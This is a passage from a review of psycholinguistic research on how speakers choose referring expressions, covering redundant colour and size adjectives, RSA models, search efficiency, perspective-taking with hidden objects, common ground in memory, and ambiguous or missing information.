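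With exponentials, a speaker who puts a weight of 30 on informativeness and faces no penalty for extra words adds redundant colour 79% of the time and redundant size 7% of the time. Degen and colleagues chose the values 0.8 and 0.99 to match these rates, which come from van Gompel and colleagues. With the same settings, the printed equation gives 99.6% and 56%. It can also reach 79% and 7% with a weight of about 23, but only if the effort of saying an extra word cuts the odds of adding it about sixteenfold. In both versions, speakers add colour more often than size because colour words are sharper, but they leave out "big" for different reasons. With exponentials, the word makes the description worse. Under the printed equation, it helps a little but isn't worth the effort, which is closer to Grice's idea.

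Degen and colleagues then fitted the model to the descriptions from their 58 pairs of players. The five numbers they let vary were the fit of size words, the fit of colour words, a penalty for each kind of word, and the weight on informativeness. The best values for fit were 0.79 for size words and 0.88 for colour words, and both penalties were close to zero. The model's rates correlated with the observed ones at r = .99 across conditions, and at r = .85 when each type of object was counted separately.

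These fitted values seem to belong to the version with exponentials. In the three-pin scene, that version predicts a redundant size word about 12% of the time with these values, while the printed equation predicts one about 93% of the time. The real speakers seldom added size. The near-zero cost therefore applies to only one version of the model, and it does not show that people don't mind saying extra words.

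Graded fit also explains why people mention a banana's colour more often when it is blue than when it is yellow. Suppose "banana" fits a yellow banana to degree 0.9, a brown one to 0.35 and a blue one to 0.1, and adding the right colour raises the fit to 0.99. With weights that Degen and colleagues picked for illustration, the model's speaker mentions the colour 5% of the time for the yellow banana, 71% for the brown one and 96% for the blue one. When they modelled real descriptions of fruit and vegetables, they relied partly on typicality ratings they collected separately.

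They did the same for nouns, where a speaker can call one animal "the dalmatian", "the dog" or "the animal". The model's predictions correlated with people's choices at r = .86 for individual targets. Here the effort of producing a word did matter, since people were less willing to use a specific name when it was long. For example, they said "chihuahua" less readily than "pug".

The correlation of .99 for the pins is limited evidence for the model, because the researchers tuned its five parameters on the same descriptions it then had to reproduce. Some of the rates were also easy to get right. For instance, hardly any speaker gave an insufficient description such as "the blue pin", and most sensible models would predict that.

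It is also unclear what the fitted degrees measure. If the only evidence that colour words are sharper is that people use them more, the explanation is circular. Degen and colleagues consider several independent sources for the difference. It may be harder to see whether something is small than whether it is blue, or people may have learned that they disagree about "small" more often. The second idea does not easily explain material words like "wooden", which people rate as even less subjective than colour words but add redundantly only about as often as size words. Circularity is less of a problem for the bananas and the dogs, because their degrees came at least partly from other people's ratings.

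The fit also doesn't show that speakers think about their listeners. The literal listener in the table misinterprets "small" a third of the time, whereas the real listeners clicked on the wrong picture in only 33 of 2,177 trials. Degen and colleagues call the literal listener a "dummy component" that starts the calculation. They don't claim that speakers consult a mental model of anyone, and say that the same pattern of words could come from habits or some other process inside the speaker.

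### Accounts that begin with the speaker

Some accounts assume that speakers readily notice colour. Degen and colleagues describe an early version, the Incremental Algorithm, which Robert Dale and Ehud Reiter published in 1995 for generating descriptions by computer. It goes through an object's properties in a fixed order, with colour before size, and keeps each one that rules out at least one remaining object. For the small blue pin, "blue" rules out the red pin and "small" then rules out the big blue one, so the program produces both words. For the big red pin, "red" rules out everything else and the program stops. The program therefore always includes the redundant colour word and never a redundant size word, whereas people vary in what they include.

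Van Gompel and colleagues' PRO model adds variation by including some properties at random. It first selects the property that singles out the target, if there is one. It then adds others with a probability that depends on how salient each property is and how eager speakers are to over-describe. The model reproduces human rates well in scenes with two objects besides the target.

Degen and colleagues, who have a rival model, object that PRO's rates stay the same when the number and variety of other objects change, whereas people's rates change. They add that van Gompel's team estimated PRO's parameters separately for each condition, which makes a close fit easier to get. Neither team in that exchange ran both models on the same data, so it doesn't establish which model fits better.

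Pechmann's idea that people start talking before they have finished looking does not fit English word order well. If speakers name the colour first because they notice it first, they should often say "the blue small pin". Pechmann heard a few descriptions like that, but English speakers nearly always put size before colour. His account also needs an extra assumption to explain why speakers use more colour words in varied scenes, such as that a colour comes to mind faster when it stands out.

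Mayn, Loy and Demberg, in *Modeling Overspecification as Uncertainty About Feature Uniqueness*, turned the idea of incomplete looking into an RSA model. Words in the model are either true or false of an object, but the speaker hasn't checked the whole scene and allows for objects they may have missed. Suppose the speaker has to describe a cartoon monster whose ears, mouth and tail all differ from those of two other monsters. Any one feature would be enough to identify it, but the speaker hasn't ruled out another monster with the same ears and a different tail, so naming the tail as well is a sensible precaution. The model generates these possible monsters by mixing the target's features with those of the other monsters. If the monsters differ only in their tails, mixing produces nothing new, and the speaker has no reason to name another feature.

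Mayn and her co-authors asked 89 people to describe such monsters. As the model predicts, people named more redundant features when all three features differed than when only one did. They also named fewer when they had to type on an on-screen keyboard with a scrambled layout. So effort does discourage redundant words, at least when typing is hard enough.

Degen and colleagues' model also predicts more redundancy when more features differ, so the experiment can't show whether redundancy comes from vague words or from an incomplete search of the display. Mayn and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations. They taught people a fixed name for every feature, to remove any doubt about what the words meant, but people then thought they should use every name every time. They also sorted the display to make it easier to check. Redundancy fell slightly, but the difference was not statistically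 significant.

### Making the listener's search easier

In Degen and colleagues' model, the speaker wants the listener to pick the right object. Rubio-Fernández (2019), in *Overinformative Speakers Are Cooperative*, argued that a redundant word can be cooperative because it speeds up the listener's search, even if the listener would have found the object without it. On this search-efficiency account, speakers weigh the effort of an extra word against the time it saves the listener.

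The account's predictions come from research on how people look for things. People take longer to find a target among more objects, unless few of the others share its colour, in which case they can find it almost immediately. Colour helps less when the other objects have similar colours. Speakers should therefore use redundant colour words most often when the display is crowded, when the target's colour is rare in it, and when the colours are easy to tell apart. *Search Efficiency Drives Reference Production Across Modalities, But Colour Is Special* (Giles, Rubio-Fernandez and Mollica, 2026) reviews earlier studies and reports all three patterns. In one study, speakers describing crowded displays used redundant colour words about seven times as often when no other object shared the target's colour.

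In Rubio-Fernández's experiments, speakers added redundant colour words more often when colour could help the listener search the display, and did not add them when the listener already knew which shape was the target. If speakers named colours purely out of habit, they should have done so in both cases.

English speakers use redundant colour words more often than Spanish speakers do, which she took as a sign that speakers are sensitive to the listener's progress in finding the object. An English listener hears "blue" before "square" and can start looking among the blue things. A Spanish listener usually hears the noun first and may have found the square before the colour arrives. But the difference could also arise because English speakers say "blue" to gain time while thinking of the noun, which Spanish speakers can't do when the noun comes first.

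Giles and colleagues designed a stricter test. Colour is usually easier to see than other properties, so in most experiments one can't tell whether people favour colour because it is colour or because it is easy to see. They removed that difference by calibrating the stimuli for each person. Participants classified sounds that changed in small steps from wood to metal, and patches that changed from yellow to orange or from blue to green. The researchers then picked sounds and colours that the person always classified the same way, and others on the border between two categories.

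Seventy-two people then played quality inspectors in a baseball bat factory. On each trial they saw the colour and heard the material of three bats that fell one after another, then typed a description of the defective one. Either colour or material was enough to identify it. When the detail the listener needed was hard to classify and the redundant one was easy, the odds of adding the redundant detail were about three times as high as in the reverse case. They were also about two and a half times as high as when both details were easy, which suggests that people weren't just naming everything they perceived clearly. Rates were low throughout. By the regression's estimate, a typical person added a redundant colour only about 8% of the time even in the condition that favoured it most. The game discouraged redundancy, because a character shrugged whenever someone over-described a filler item.

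The odds of adding a redundant colour were still about four times the odds of adding a redundant material, although the researchers had matched the two for difficulty. But people saw the colours and heard the materials, so the comparison did not separate the type of property from the sense used to perceive it. Speakers may have assumed that a co-worker can check a bat's colour at a glance but has to drop the bat to hear what it is made of.

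A second experiment therefore used only pictures. Sixty people described shapes that differed either in colour, with a similar blue and green, or in the direction of their stripes, which stood out. On the critical trials, the shape's name was always enough to identify it. Participants built their descriptions by clicking on buttons, so long words took no more effort than short ones, and one group had the rarer words "teal" and "jade" in place of "blue" and "green". According to the regression, people added the redundant detail about 73% of the time with the common colour words, 68% with the rare ones and 50% with the stripes.

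Giles and colleagues conclude that neither visual salience nor the effort of producing the word can fully explain the preference for colour. The second experiment supports this less strongly than its 1,994 descriptions suggest, because each group had only twenty people, and people in such tasks tend to stick to one way of describing things. The analysis did not account for this, so it overstates how certain the difference is. The experiment also found no clear effect of the number of objects in the display or the number that shared the target's colour. Both should matter if speakers are trying to shorten a search, but the experiment was too small to rule out such effects.

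We don't yet know why colour is special. Giles and colleagues suggest that speakers may have learned from experience that naming the colour usually works, so they do it even where it helps little. Or speakers may name colours because colours often matter to what people are doing. Degen and colleagues mention Rubio-Fernández's finding that people add redundant colours more often for clothes than for geometric shapes, which fits the second suggestion, perhaps because colour matters when choosing what to wear or buy. If that is right, a shopping assistant that hears "the blue jacket" learns that colour is worth asking about, but not that this customer likes blue.

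### Do speakers adapt to the listener and the scene?

If redundant colour words are meant to speed up a search, people should use more of them with listeners who search slowly. Taliaferro and Schulz (2026), in *Brown Bear, Brown Bear, What Do You See?*, tested this with children, who are slower than adults at finding things in a display. They told 240 English speakers that either a child or an adult would later listen to their recordings and find the shapes they described. Every shape in a display was different, so "the square" was always enough. People used more colour words for the child than for the adult. Parents of young children did this no more than people without children. Spanish speakers also used more colour words for children.

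To check whether adults simply give children more information of every kind, Taliaferro and Schulz ran a version with 120 people in which all eight shapes had the same colour, so naming the colour could not narrow the search. Speakers then used colour words about equally for children and adults. The search-efficiency account predicts this result, but the sample was smaller and may have missed a real difference. A stronger test would directly compare the effect of the listener's age between the two kinds of display.

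The main analyses also ignored differences between speakers, so they treated ten descriptions from one person almost as if they came from ten people. Taliaferro and Schulz recruited more participants and ran a combined analysis of 720 people that included these differences. The estimated effect was in the same direction but implausibly large, multiplying the odds of a colour word by more than ten billion. Most people probably either always named the colour or never did, so the analysis could not produce a realistic estimate. Only 240 of the 720 had been part of the original random assignment to a child or an adult.

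Two other findings count against a simple version of the account. First, people used no more colour words when the display had eight shapes than when it had two. The researchers suggest that differences between participants' screens, or the absence of a live listener, may have hidden an effect of display size. Second, children aged four to seven rarely added colour for anyone, though those aged eight to ten added more for a two-year-old than for an adult. No participant in these experiments saw a child struggle to find a shape.

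An average can also hide that only some speakers adapt. *Rational over-specification in visually-situated comprehension and production* (Tourtouri, Delogu and colleagues, 2019) measured how much each word reduces the listener's uncertainty. With six equally likely objects, the listener starts with 2.58 bits of uncertainty, where one bit is the uncertainty of a coin toss. If two of the six are blue and four are striped, "blue" removes 1.58 bits and "striped" only 0.58. A speaker might need to say "striped" to tell two blue balls apart, but "blue" would narrow the search faster.

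Pairs of German speakers played a game with such displays, and the 45 speakers in the analysis fell into distinct groups:

- Three almost always gave the shortest sufficient description.
- Sixteen nearly always named both colour and pattern.
- Ten nearly always added colour but rarely added pattern.
- Sixteen varied their descriptions.

Only the speakers who varied were sensitive to how useful the words were. When colour narrowed the options more than pattern did, the regression estimates are that they added a redundant colour word about 56% of the time and a redundant pattern word about 5% of the time. When pattern narrowed the options more, the estimates are about 40% for colour and 11% for pattern. The researchers formed the groups after seeing how people behaved, so these results need to be replicated with new speakers. But they suggest that at most about a third of the speakers in the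 study adjusted their extra words to the scene.

### Do redundant words help listeners?

The search-efficiency account also requires that listeners benefit from redundancy. Arts, Maes and colleagues (2011), in *Overspecification facilitates object identification*, had people read a description such as "the round button" and then find that button on a panel of four. Despite the title, redundancy made no difference overall: people took an average of 1,142 milliseconds after redundant descriptions and 1,132 after minimal ones. The effect depended on the kind of detail added. Adding "at the top left" to "the round button" cut the time from 1,214 milliseconds to 1,030, but adding "large" to "the button at the top left" raised it from 1,073 to 1,158.

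Arts and colleagues started timing only after the reader had finished the description and the panel had appeared. Their measurements therefore leave out the time needed to read the extra words, which someone following real instructions has to spend.

Tourtouri and her co-authors found a clearer benefit with spoken instructions. Listeners looked at six objects, heard a German sentence meaning "Find the blue ball", and then indicated which side of the screen the ball was on. They answered in 614 milliseconds on average when the adjective was redundant and 656 when it was necessary. A measure of mental effort based on pupil size was also lower on the noun after a redundant adjective. When the adjective ruled out more objects, listeners put more effort into processing it and less into the noun that followed.

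Other experiments suggest that redundancy hinders listeners. Tourtouri and colleagues describe a 2011 study in which Engelhardt and others recorded electrical activity from the scalp (EEG) while people looked at just two objects. Redundant adjectives produced a larger response of the kind researchers associate with words that are hard to fit into their context. Degen and colleagues report that listeners in that study were also slower to identify the object, and that redundant size adjectives slowed them more than redundant colour ones. Davies and Katsos also found slower responses to redundant descriptions.

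Degen and colleagues suggest how both sets of results could be right. People process expected words faster than surprising ones, so a redundant word may help where speakers usually add one and hinder where they usually don't. Hardly anyone would use an adjective with two objects of different shapes, and Davies and Katsos had deliberately selected objects that people describe without one. Tourtouri and colleagues used more varied displays, where an adjective is unsurprising. Degen and colleagues offer this explanation as speculation, and they arrived at it after seeing the results. One could test it by using their model to calculate how surprising each description is and then timing listeners.

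Listeners' eye movements suggest that they sometimes expect an adjective to distinguish between similar objects. In Tourtouri and colleagues' experiment, people who heard a pattern word such as "striped" looked more at a striped object if there was another object of the same kind with a different pattern than at a striped object that was the only one of its kind. Colour words had no clear effect of this kind, perhaps because people have learned that speakers mention colour for no particular reason. The researchers suggest a simpler possible explanation, which is that the pattern words were about 200 milliseconds longer and so gave listeners more time to draw the inference.

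The team then ran two more EEG experiments, using redundant adjectives in complex scenes. Tourtouri, Delogu and Crocker (2021), in *Rational Redundancy in Referring Expressions*, report support both for Grice's view that needless words cause difficulty and for the view that such words help by reducing uncertainty. They argue that the two results are compatible once we consider what the speaker and listener know they share.

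## Experiments in which the speaker sees what the listener cannot

In most reference games, the speaker and the listener see the same objects. When a speaker says "the small pin" because a bigger pin lies next to it, the word "small" helps the listener too, so we can't tell whether the speaker chose it based on their own view or the listener's. To find out, psychologists hide one of the objects from the listener.

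Suppose a speaker has to ask a listener for a small triangle. The speaker also sees a circle and a big triangle, and knows that a barrier hides the big triangle from the listener. The listener sees only one triangle, so "the triangle" is enough. A speaker who says "the small triangle" is contrasting it with an object the listener cannot see, and researchers call this leaking privileged information. To check that the hidden triangle prompts the word "small", they also collect descriptions of displays in which both people see both triangles, or in which the hidden object has a different shape.

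In this design, egocentric speakers overspecify, but the listener can still find the triangle despite the extra word. The speaker's task is also unusually easy, because the barrier is a constant reminder of what the listener can't see. *Are you thinking what I'm thinking?* (2024) points out that most experiments on audience design define a person's perspective by what they can physically see. In ordinary conversation, people more often have to remember what someone has or hasn't heard about.

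### Planning first and checking afterwards

Horton and Keysar (1996), in *When do speakers take into account common ground?*, used the hidden-object design with and without time pressure. According to *Common Ground*, a University of Edinburgh course page, speakers with unlimited time said "the big triangle" only when the listener could see the smaller triangle too. Under time pressure, their use of size words no longer depended on what the listener could see.

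Horton and Keysar concluded that speakers first plan an utterance from what they themselves see, without considering the listener. They then check the plan against common ground and correct it if they have the time and attention. A deadline cuts the check short, so speakers carry out the egocentric plan uncorrected.

The result fits this account, but speakers who slowly considered the listener's view from the start would give the same descriptions, because a deadline would interrupt them before they finished. The experiment is therefore better evidence that allowing for the listener takes effort than that it happens as a second step.

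In a 2007 paper quoted in *Shifting ground* (Hochstein and Barner, 2014), Keysar took the stronger position that people don't systematically use their listeners' beliefs to design what they say. On this view, speakers seem considerate because they and their listeners usually know the same things. Someone who says "the printer" in an office with one printer will be understood whether or not they thought about the listener. Only unusual situations, such as when a barrier on a table blocks the listener's view, would show whether speakers consider what their listeners know.

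### Speakers with a secret to keep

If speakers leak hidden information only by oversight, they should be able to stop when they have a reason to. *Don't Talk About Pink Elephants!* (Wardlow Lane, Groisman and Ferreira, 2006) tested this by giving speakers such a reason. Speakers hid one object from the listener and then described another, and both players earned a point if the listener picked the described object. In half of the game, the listener could earn extra points by guessing the hidden object, and the experimenters told speakers not to let that happen.

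The instruction backfired in *Perspective-Taking in Referential Communication* (Damen, van der Wijst and colleagues, 2018). Without it, speakers mentioned size in 5.4% of descriptions when the hidden object was a bigger or smaller version of the target, and in 0.5% when it had a different shape. With it, the rates were 14.4% and 1.4%.

These figures also indicate how much a listener could learn from a leak. Suppose the listener thinks there is a 50% chance that the hidden object matches the target's shape. After hearing "small", the listener should be a little over 90% sure that it does, whether or not the speaker was told to conceal the object. However, that instruction made leaks nearly three times as common.

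The usual explanation comes from the psychologist Daniel Wegner, who proposed that people trying not to think of something have to keep watching for it, which keeps it in mind. Wardlow Lane's doctoral dissertation, *Not saying what's on your mind*, describes two further tests. In the first, done with Ferreira, speakers mentioned hidden objects more when those objects were salient to them, even though this could make the listener fail. In the second, speakers played sellers dealing with a buyer, and they leaked more when they were told not to and had a financial reason to comply. Wardlow Lane and Liersch (2012) published the second result in *Can you keep a secret?*

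Kaland, Krahmer and Swerts (2011), in *Salient in the mind, salient in prosody*, repeated the concealment experiment with 42 Dutch speakers and added colour. They also objected to counting adjectives, because people use redundant ones even when nobody has hidden anything. A speaker may therefore say "small" out of habit rather than as a hint.

Their own results suggest that habit explains a great deal. In each display, the figures differed in either size or colour, but not both. When the hidden figure differed in size and speakers had no secret to keep, they mentioned size 36% of the time. But the published averages imply that, across all the instructions, speakers also mentioned size about a third of the time when every figure was the same size. For colour, the two rates were 56% and about 55%, so most of these adjectives probably had nothing to do with the hidden figure.

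Telling speakers to keep a secret raised the rate at which they mentioned the revealing property by 13 to 17 percentage points. The rate for the other property rose by only 5 to 8 points, which could have been chance. So Kaland and colleagues' experiment supports the finding that speakers leak what they are trying to hide, but it is much weaker evidence that they leak information when they have no secret.

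The researchers hoped that tone of voice would distinguish adjectives that hinted at the hidden figure from adjectives used out of habit. Speakers with a secret pronounced the adjective at a higher pitch, relative to the noun, than speakers whose listeners could see everything, and 13 raters heard it as more prominent. But the comparison left out the ambiguous cases, which are redundant adjectives from speakers who had a hidden figure but no secret.

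### Reminding speakers of the listener's view

Damen and colleagues asked whether speakers would leak less information about a hidden card if someone made them think about the listener just before they spoke. They analysed 90 pairs of Dutch-speaking students, who sat on opposite sides of a table with four cards between them. In each of 40 rounds, the speaker placed a barrier in front of one card and described another. The three cards the listener could see showed different shapes of the same size and colour, so naming the shape was always enough to identify the right card. The shape on the hidden card differed from them in size or colour.

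A third of the speakers played the game with no extra task. Another third first had to select, on a private screen, the three figures the listener could see, and the rest had to select the four figures they could see themselves. The researchers counted the adjectives that matched the hidden contrast, such as "small" when the hidden figure was bigger.

Damen and colleagues expected speakers who had just considered the listener to leak the least and those who had considered themselves to leak the most. In the first experiment, which produced 3,600 descriptions, the self-focused group instead leaked the least. The researchers thought the question might have made these speakers more self-conscious and therefore more careful. They ran a second experiment with 103 pairs, in which speakers answered the question using cards on the table while the experimenter watched.

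| What speakers did before each description | First experiment: descriptions mentioning the hidden contrast | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 50% | 32% |
| Picked out what the listener could see | 45% | 28% |
| Picked out what they could see themselves | 29% | 39% |

This time the self-focused group revealed hidden information most often, and its members were no more self-conscious than the other participants. None of the differences between groups was statistically significant in either experiment. Damen and colleagues concluded that egocentrism had prevailed, because speakers who had just identified what the listener could see still mentioned the hidden contrast.

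However, the experiments can't rule out a useful effect of the reminder. In the first one, 59 of the 90 speakers either mentioned the contrasting property in every round or never used an adjective, so the 3,600 descriptions carry little more information than one description from each speaker would. Based on the spread Damen and colleagues report, the 21-point gap between the baseline and self-focused groups has a 95% interval from about zero to more than 40 points. Thinking about the listener lowered the rate by four or five points in both experiments, but the combined results are also consistent with a true reduction of fifteen points.

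The fixed strategies also make it doubtful that the adjectives were leaks. Someone who says "the small blue triangle" in round one and keeps to that formula for 40 rounds will mention the hidden contrast every time without looking at the hidden card. If the hidden card prompted the adjective, speakers should have used it more when that card showed the same shape as the target, which makes the contrast more obvious. Wardlow Lane and colleagues had found a tenfold difference between the two cases. Damen and colleagues found rates of 43% against 40% in the first experiment and 35% against 31% in the second, and neither difference was significant.

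They suggest that speakers in earlier work noticed the hidden object more because they had also been told to conceal it. Kaland and colleagues offer a different reason for the high rates in their own study, which used the same kind of display. All their displays contained a difference in size or colour, whereas Wardlow Lane and colleagues' control displays did not. Constant variation may encourage people to name those properties routinely. Damen and colleagues' second experiment fits this idea. It used two colours instead of the six in their first, and the share of speakers with a fixed strategy fell from 66% to 43%, although the researchers also changed several other things.

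Speakers also had little reason to stop using unneeded adjectives. Every listener found every target, and nobody lost points for using too many words. In the baseline group of the first experiment, listeners rated the speaker's redundancy at 1.6 on a scale from 1 to 10, although half of the descriptions contained an unneeded adjective. During the game, only one listener asked why the speaker kept mentioning size or colour, and that speaker dropped the extra words within a few rounds. After the game, however, almost all the listeners asked whether the hidden figure had inspired the adjectives, so they had apparently been wondering what the words meant without saying so.

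Speakers who said afterwards that they had taken the listener's view into account leaked less. This may mean that people who try harder succeed, or that speakers who had used plain descriptions later decided they must have been considerate.

### Telling a story once

In a set of experiments on "a" and "the", Hochstein and Barner had each participant speak only once, so that no one could settle into a routine. The participant picked one stuffed animal from a row of twelve, for instance one of three identical monkeys, and watched an experimenter act out a short story in which the animal found some food and ate it. A second person then came in and asked what had happened. This person had never seen the monkey, so the natural way to begin was "a monkey". A speaker who says "the monkey" assumes that the listener already knows which one.

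Twelve of 23 participants said "the" to the newcomer. When the newcomer was another student who knew nothing about the study, 8 of 21 did. With an explicit reminder that the listener had no idea which animal they had picked, 8 of 20 did, and with a move to a different room, 11 of 21 did. Among participants who told the story to the person who had acted it out, 19 of 22 said "the". So people adjusted to what the listener knew, but across the four versions with a newcomer, nearly half still spoke as though the newcomer had been watching.

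The groups were too small to reveal anything but a large effect of the reminder. Saying "the monkey" may also be less egocentric than it looks, since novels and jokes often begin this way to bring the audience straight into the scene. Still, the result is hard to attribute to the artificiality of reference games, because nobody had asked these speakers to identify anything, and most people choose between "a" and "the" without noticing.

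### Evidence that speakers adapt

Other researchers have found that speakers take the listener's knowledge into account quickly and well. Damen and colleagues cite a 2002 study of children by Nadig and Sedivy, among others, as evidence that common ground can affect speech from an early stage of planning. Much of the later argument concerned names. Wu and Keysar taught pairs of people invented names for 24 unfamiliar shapes. Some pairs learned 18 of the names together and others only 6, and the speaker learned the rest alone. When speakers later had to direct their partner to a shape, they used its name more often if the partner had learned it. But speakers who shared most of the names with their partner used more names overall. Wu and Keysar took this to mean that people rely on a rule of thumb, treating someone who shares a lot of their knowledge as if that person shared nearly all of it.

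Heller, Gorman and Tanenhaus looked at what speakers said besides the name. According to Hochstein and Barner, speakers tended to give the name alone when the partner knew it and to add a description when the partner didn't. For example, a speaker might say "the blick" to a partner who knew the name and "the blick, the one with the spikes" to one who didn't. If we count only the names, the speaker in the second case has used a word the listener can't understand. But the added description indicates that the speaker knew the name wouldn't be enough. The speaker may have had a reason to include the name anyway, such as teaching it to the partner.

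How much speakers adapt also depends on what they want and who is listening. Brown and Dell found in 1987 that people retelling a story were more likely to mention a tool if it was unusual, such as a spoon used to hammer in a nail. Lockridge and Brennan later found that this preference was stronger when the listener had no picture of the event. Damen and colleagues describe work by Yoon and others in which speakers asking for information adjusted to the listener more than speakers giving it. This may be because people are more careful when they need something from the listener.

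### Memory for what someone knows

Horton, who had proposed the planning-and-checking account with Keysar, later developed a different one with Richard Gerrig. In *Conversational Common Ground and Memory Processes in Language Production* (2005), they argue that people don't keep a special record of what they share with each acquaintance. Seeing a friend brings to mind things connected with that friend, just as returning to a place brings back what happened there. Speakers use whatever comes to mind in time. On this account, how well they adapt to a listener depends on how easily they can retrieve the right memories, with no separate stage of egocentric planning.

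Horton and Gerrig (2005), in *The impact of memory demands on audience design during language production*, tested this with 24 groups of three students. In each group, one student repeatedly described picture cards of animals to two partners at different times. In half the groups, the speaker could easily remember who had seen what, because one partner had worked with, say, all the birds and dogs and the other with all the fish and frogs. In the other half, this was hard to remember because each partner had worked with two cards of every kind.

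In a final round with each partner, the speaker described all sixteen cards, half of them new to that partner. A phrase that had worked before, such as "the firecracker bird", would mean nothing to someone who had never seen the card. The researchers therefore counted how often speakers revised their earlier description, but only when the new words came before or inside the old phrase. A speaker might add words at the end just because the partner had stayed silent.

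When the division of cards was easy to remember, speakers revised 57% of their descriptions of new cards and 35% of their descriptions of familiar ones. When it was hard, the rates were 44% and 36%. Both groups adapted, but the gap was significantly smaller in the harder version, at 8 points rather than 22. Speakers began their descriptions after about 2.3 seconds in both versions, so those in the harder one did not compensate by taking longer to think. They seem to have relied on what they remembered in that time and left it to their partners to ask if something was unclear.

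The University of Edinburgh's page on common ground describes later experiments by Horton that support a role for ordinary memory. Speakers retrieved words more easily when they were with a partner they associated with those words, even when the association was with a whole category, such as musical instruments.

Horton and Gerrig also distinguish between judging what a listener knows and putting that judgment into words. If a speaker says "Jessica's going to help" to someone who has never met her, the reply may be "Who is Jessica?" If the listener knows two Jessicas, the reply may be "Which Jessica do you mean?" This distinction helps interpret Damen and colleagues' results. Moments before speaking, their speakers had correctly identified what the listener could see, so the extra adjectives can't have come from misjudging the listener's view. The speakers either didn't use what they knew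 or saw no need to.

### Mixing the two views

If speakers are neither fully egocentric nor fully considerate, a model can give some weight to each possibility. Heller, Mozuraitis and Stevenson took this approach, which in its simplest form looks like this:

$$P(u \mid o) = w\,P_{\text{shared}}(u \mid o) + (1-w)\,P_{\text{own}}(u \mid o)$$

Here $P_{\text{shared}}$ is the chance that a speaker would use description $u$ for object $o$ if the shared objects were the only ones, and $P_{\text{own}}$ is the same chance if the speaker considered every object they can see. The weight $w$ is 1 for a speaker who always respects common ground and 0 for one who always ignores it.

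Wardlow Lane and colleagues' speakers mentioned size 0.5% of the time when the hidden object had a different shape, which can stand in for $P_{\text{shared}}$. Kaland and colleagues' speakers nearly always included an adjective when the listener needed it, so $P_{\text{own}}$ is close to 100%. With these values, a leakage rate of 5.4% implies that Wardlow Lane's speakers gave their own view a weight of about 5%. When they had a secret to keep, the weight rose to about 13%.

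The same calculation for "a" and "the" gives a very different weight. The speakers in Hochstein and Barner's four versions gave their own view a weight of a little over half, if we assume that people who considered only the newcomer's knowledge would never say "the monkey" and people who considered only their own would say it 86% of the time. We can't estimate a weight for Damen and colleagues' speakers, because the hidden figure always differed in size or colour and there is no rate for displays without such a contrast.

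Published estimates vary too. *Grammatical Perspective-Taking in Comprehension and Production* (2023) reports that Ryskin and colleagues re-analysed Mozuraitis's data and found a moderate bias towards the speaker's own view, whereas speakers in an experiment by Hawkins and colleagues almost always took the listener's view into account. The 2023 paper's own experiments studied language that depends on someone's viewpoint, as "come" and "go" do, and found a much stronger bias towards the speaker's view than recent work on describing objects had found. An estimate of the bias that fits one task may therefore be badly wrong for another.

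As with redundant colour words, the average can hide differences between speakers. In Damen and colleagues' first experiment, most speakers did the same thing in every round, so a listener who has heard ten descriptions from one of them can predict the eleventh much better from those ten than from the group average.

Hawkins, Gweon and Goodman (2018), in *The division of labor in communication*, offer a reason why the weight a speaker gives to the listener's view varies. Considering another person's view is work, and either party can do it. How much a speaker should do depends on how much the listener is likely to do. This develops an older idea, which the review *Direct and indirect linguistic measures of common ground in dialogue studies* (2023) calls the principle of least collaborative effort. People try to minimise their combined work, so a speaker will sometimes take extra trouble to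 save the listener more.

Hawkins and colleagues reversed the usual design by hiding parts of the display from the speaker. Speakers knew that the listener might see other objects there, but not which ones, so they gave more detailed descriptions. The extra detail guarded against objects that the speaker couldn't see, whereas "small" in Wardlow Lane and colleagues' game reflected the speaker's failure to set aside an object that the listener couldn't see. A listener can't tell which of these reasons explains an extra adjective without knowing who could see what.

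### What both sides accept

Researchers who stress egocentrism and those who stress adaptation now disagree mainly about whether speakers consider the listener's perspective when they first plan what to say or only when they correct it later. Damen and colleagues' review describes a middle position, in which speakers draw on both shared and privileged information and differ in how well they can hold back their own perspective. Both camps accept that speakers adapt less when they are in a hurry or can't easily remember what the listener knows. Feedback helps speakers adapt, and they may count on getting it, which is reasonable when the listener can ask a question at once.

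For someone reading a finished message, whose view it reflects matters more than the order in which the speaker planned it. Suppose a customer's screen shows two JetBlue flights, one cheap and one expensive, and the booking agent's screen shows only the cheap one. The customer asks for "the cheap JetBlue flight". If the agent assumes they both see the same list, "cheap" seems unnecessary, and the agent may conclude that the customer cares about price. But the customer may have used the word only to tell the two flights apart.

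## Experiments on missing and ambiguous information

Leaving out something the listener needs breaks the first part of Grice's maxim of Quantity, which he never doubted. People rarely do this in simple reference games. Speakers omitted a necessary detail in about 2% of Engelhardt and colleagues' trials with two apples, and in about 3% of Davies and Katsos's trials with two objects of the same kind. *Cognitive Modeling of Individual Variation in Reference Production and Comprehension* reports a web experiment in which people described one of three objects for a friend looking at the same picture. Many wrote more than the friend needed, such as "the blue cube in front of the red ball", and only a few wrote a description that fitted more than one object.

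These counts depend on the scene, not on what the listener does. A listener can guess correctly from an underspecified description, and can also fail with a description that the speaker had good reason to think was enough.

Failures of that sort are common when the objects have no ready names. Hawkins, Frank and Goodman had one player describe tangrams, abstract figures made of geometric pieces, so that a listener could pick each one out of a set of twelve. According to *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (2026), listeners who chose without saying anything were wrong 23% of the time in the first round, compared with 1.5% for Degen and colleagues' listeners, who chose among pins and combs. Tangram listeners who replied before choosing were wrong 20% of the time. The difference between 23% and 20% could be chance, but listeners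 decided whether to speak, so those who did may have received vaguer descriptions. The 23% also includes cases in which the speaker gave plenty of detail but the listener couldn't see how the description fit the figure.

### Similar objects and ambiguous words

Speakers notice some ambiguities much more readily than others. In *How do speakers avoid ambiguous linguistic expressions?* (2005), Ferreira, Slevc and Rogers had people describe a target such as a bat (the animal). Some displays also contained a larger one, and others contained a baseball bat, which shares only its name with the animal. Speakers almost always distinguished the two animals, but only sometimes avoided the bare word "bat" when the other object was a baseball bat.

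A likely reason is that speakers can see that two animals of the same kind are alike before choosing any words. The baseball bat can cause confusion only once the speaker has chosen "bat", and by then it may be too late to change. Two further results fit this explanation. Speakers who were also about to describe the baseball bat were no better at avoiding the ambiguous word for the animal. But once they had said "bat" for one object, they consistently avoided it for the other.

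A customer stating a preference may use an ambiguous word only once, so the ambiguity may never become obvious to them. For example, many travellers who ask for a "direct flight" want one that doesn't stop, but airlines also use the term for a flight that lands on the way and continues under the same number. Nothing in front of the customer points to the second meaning.

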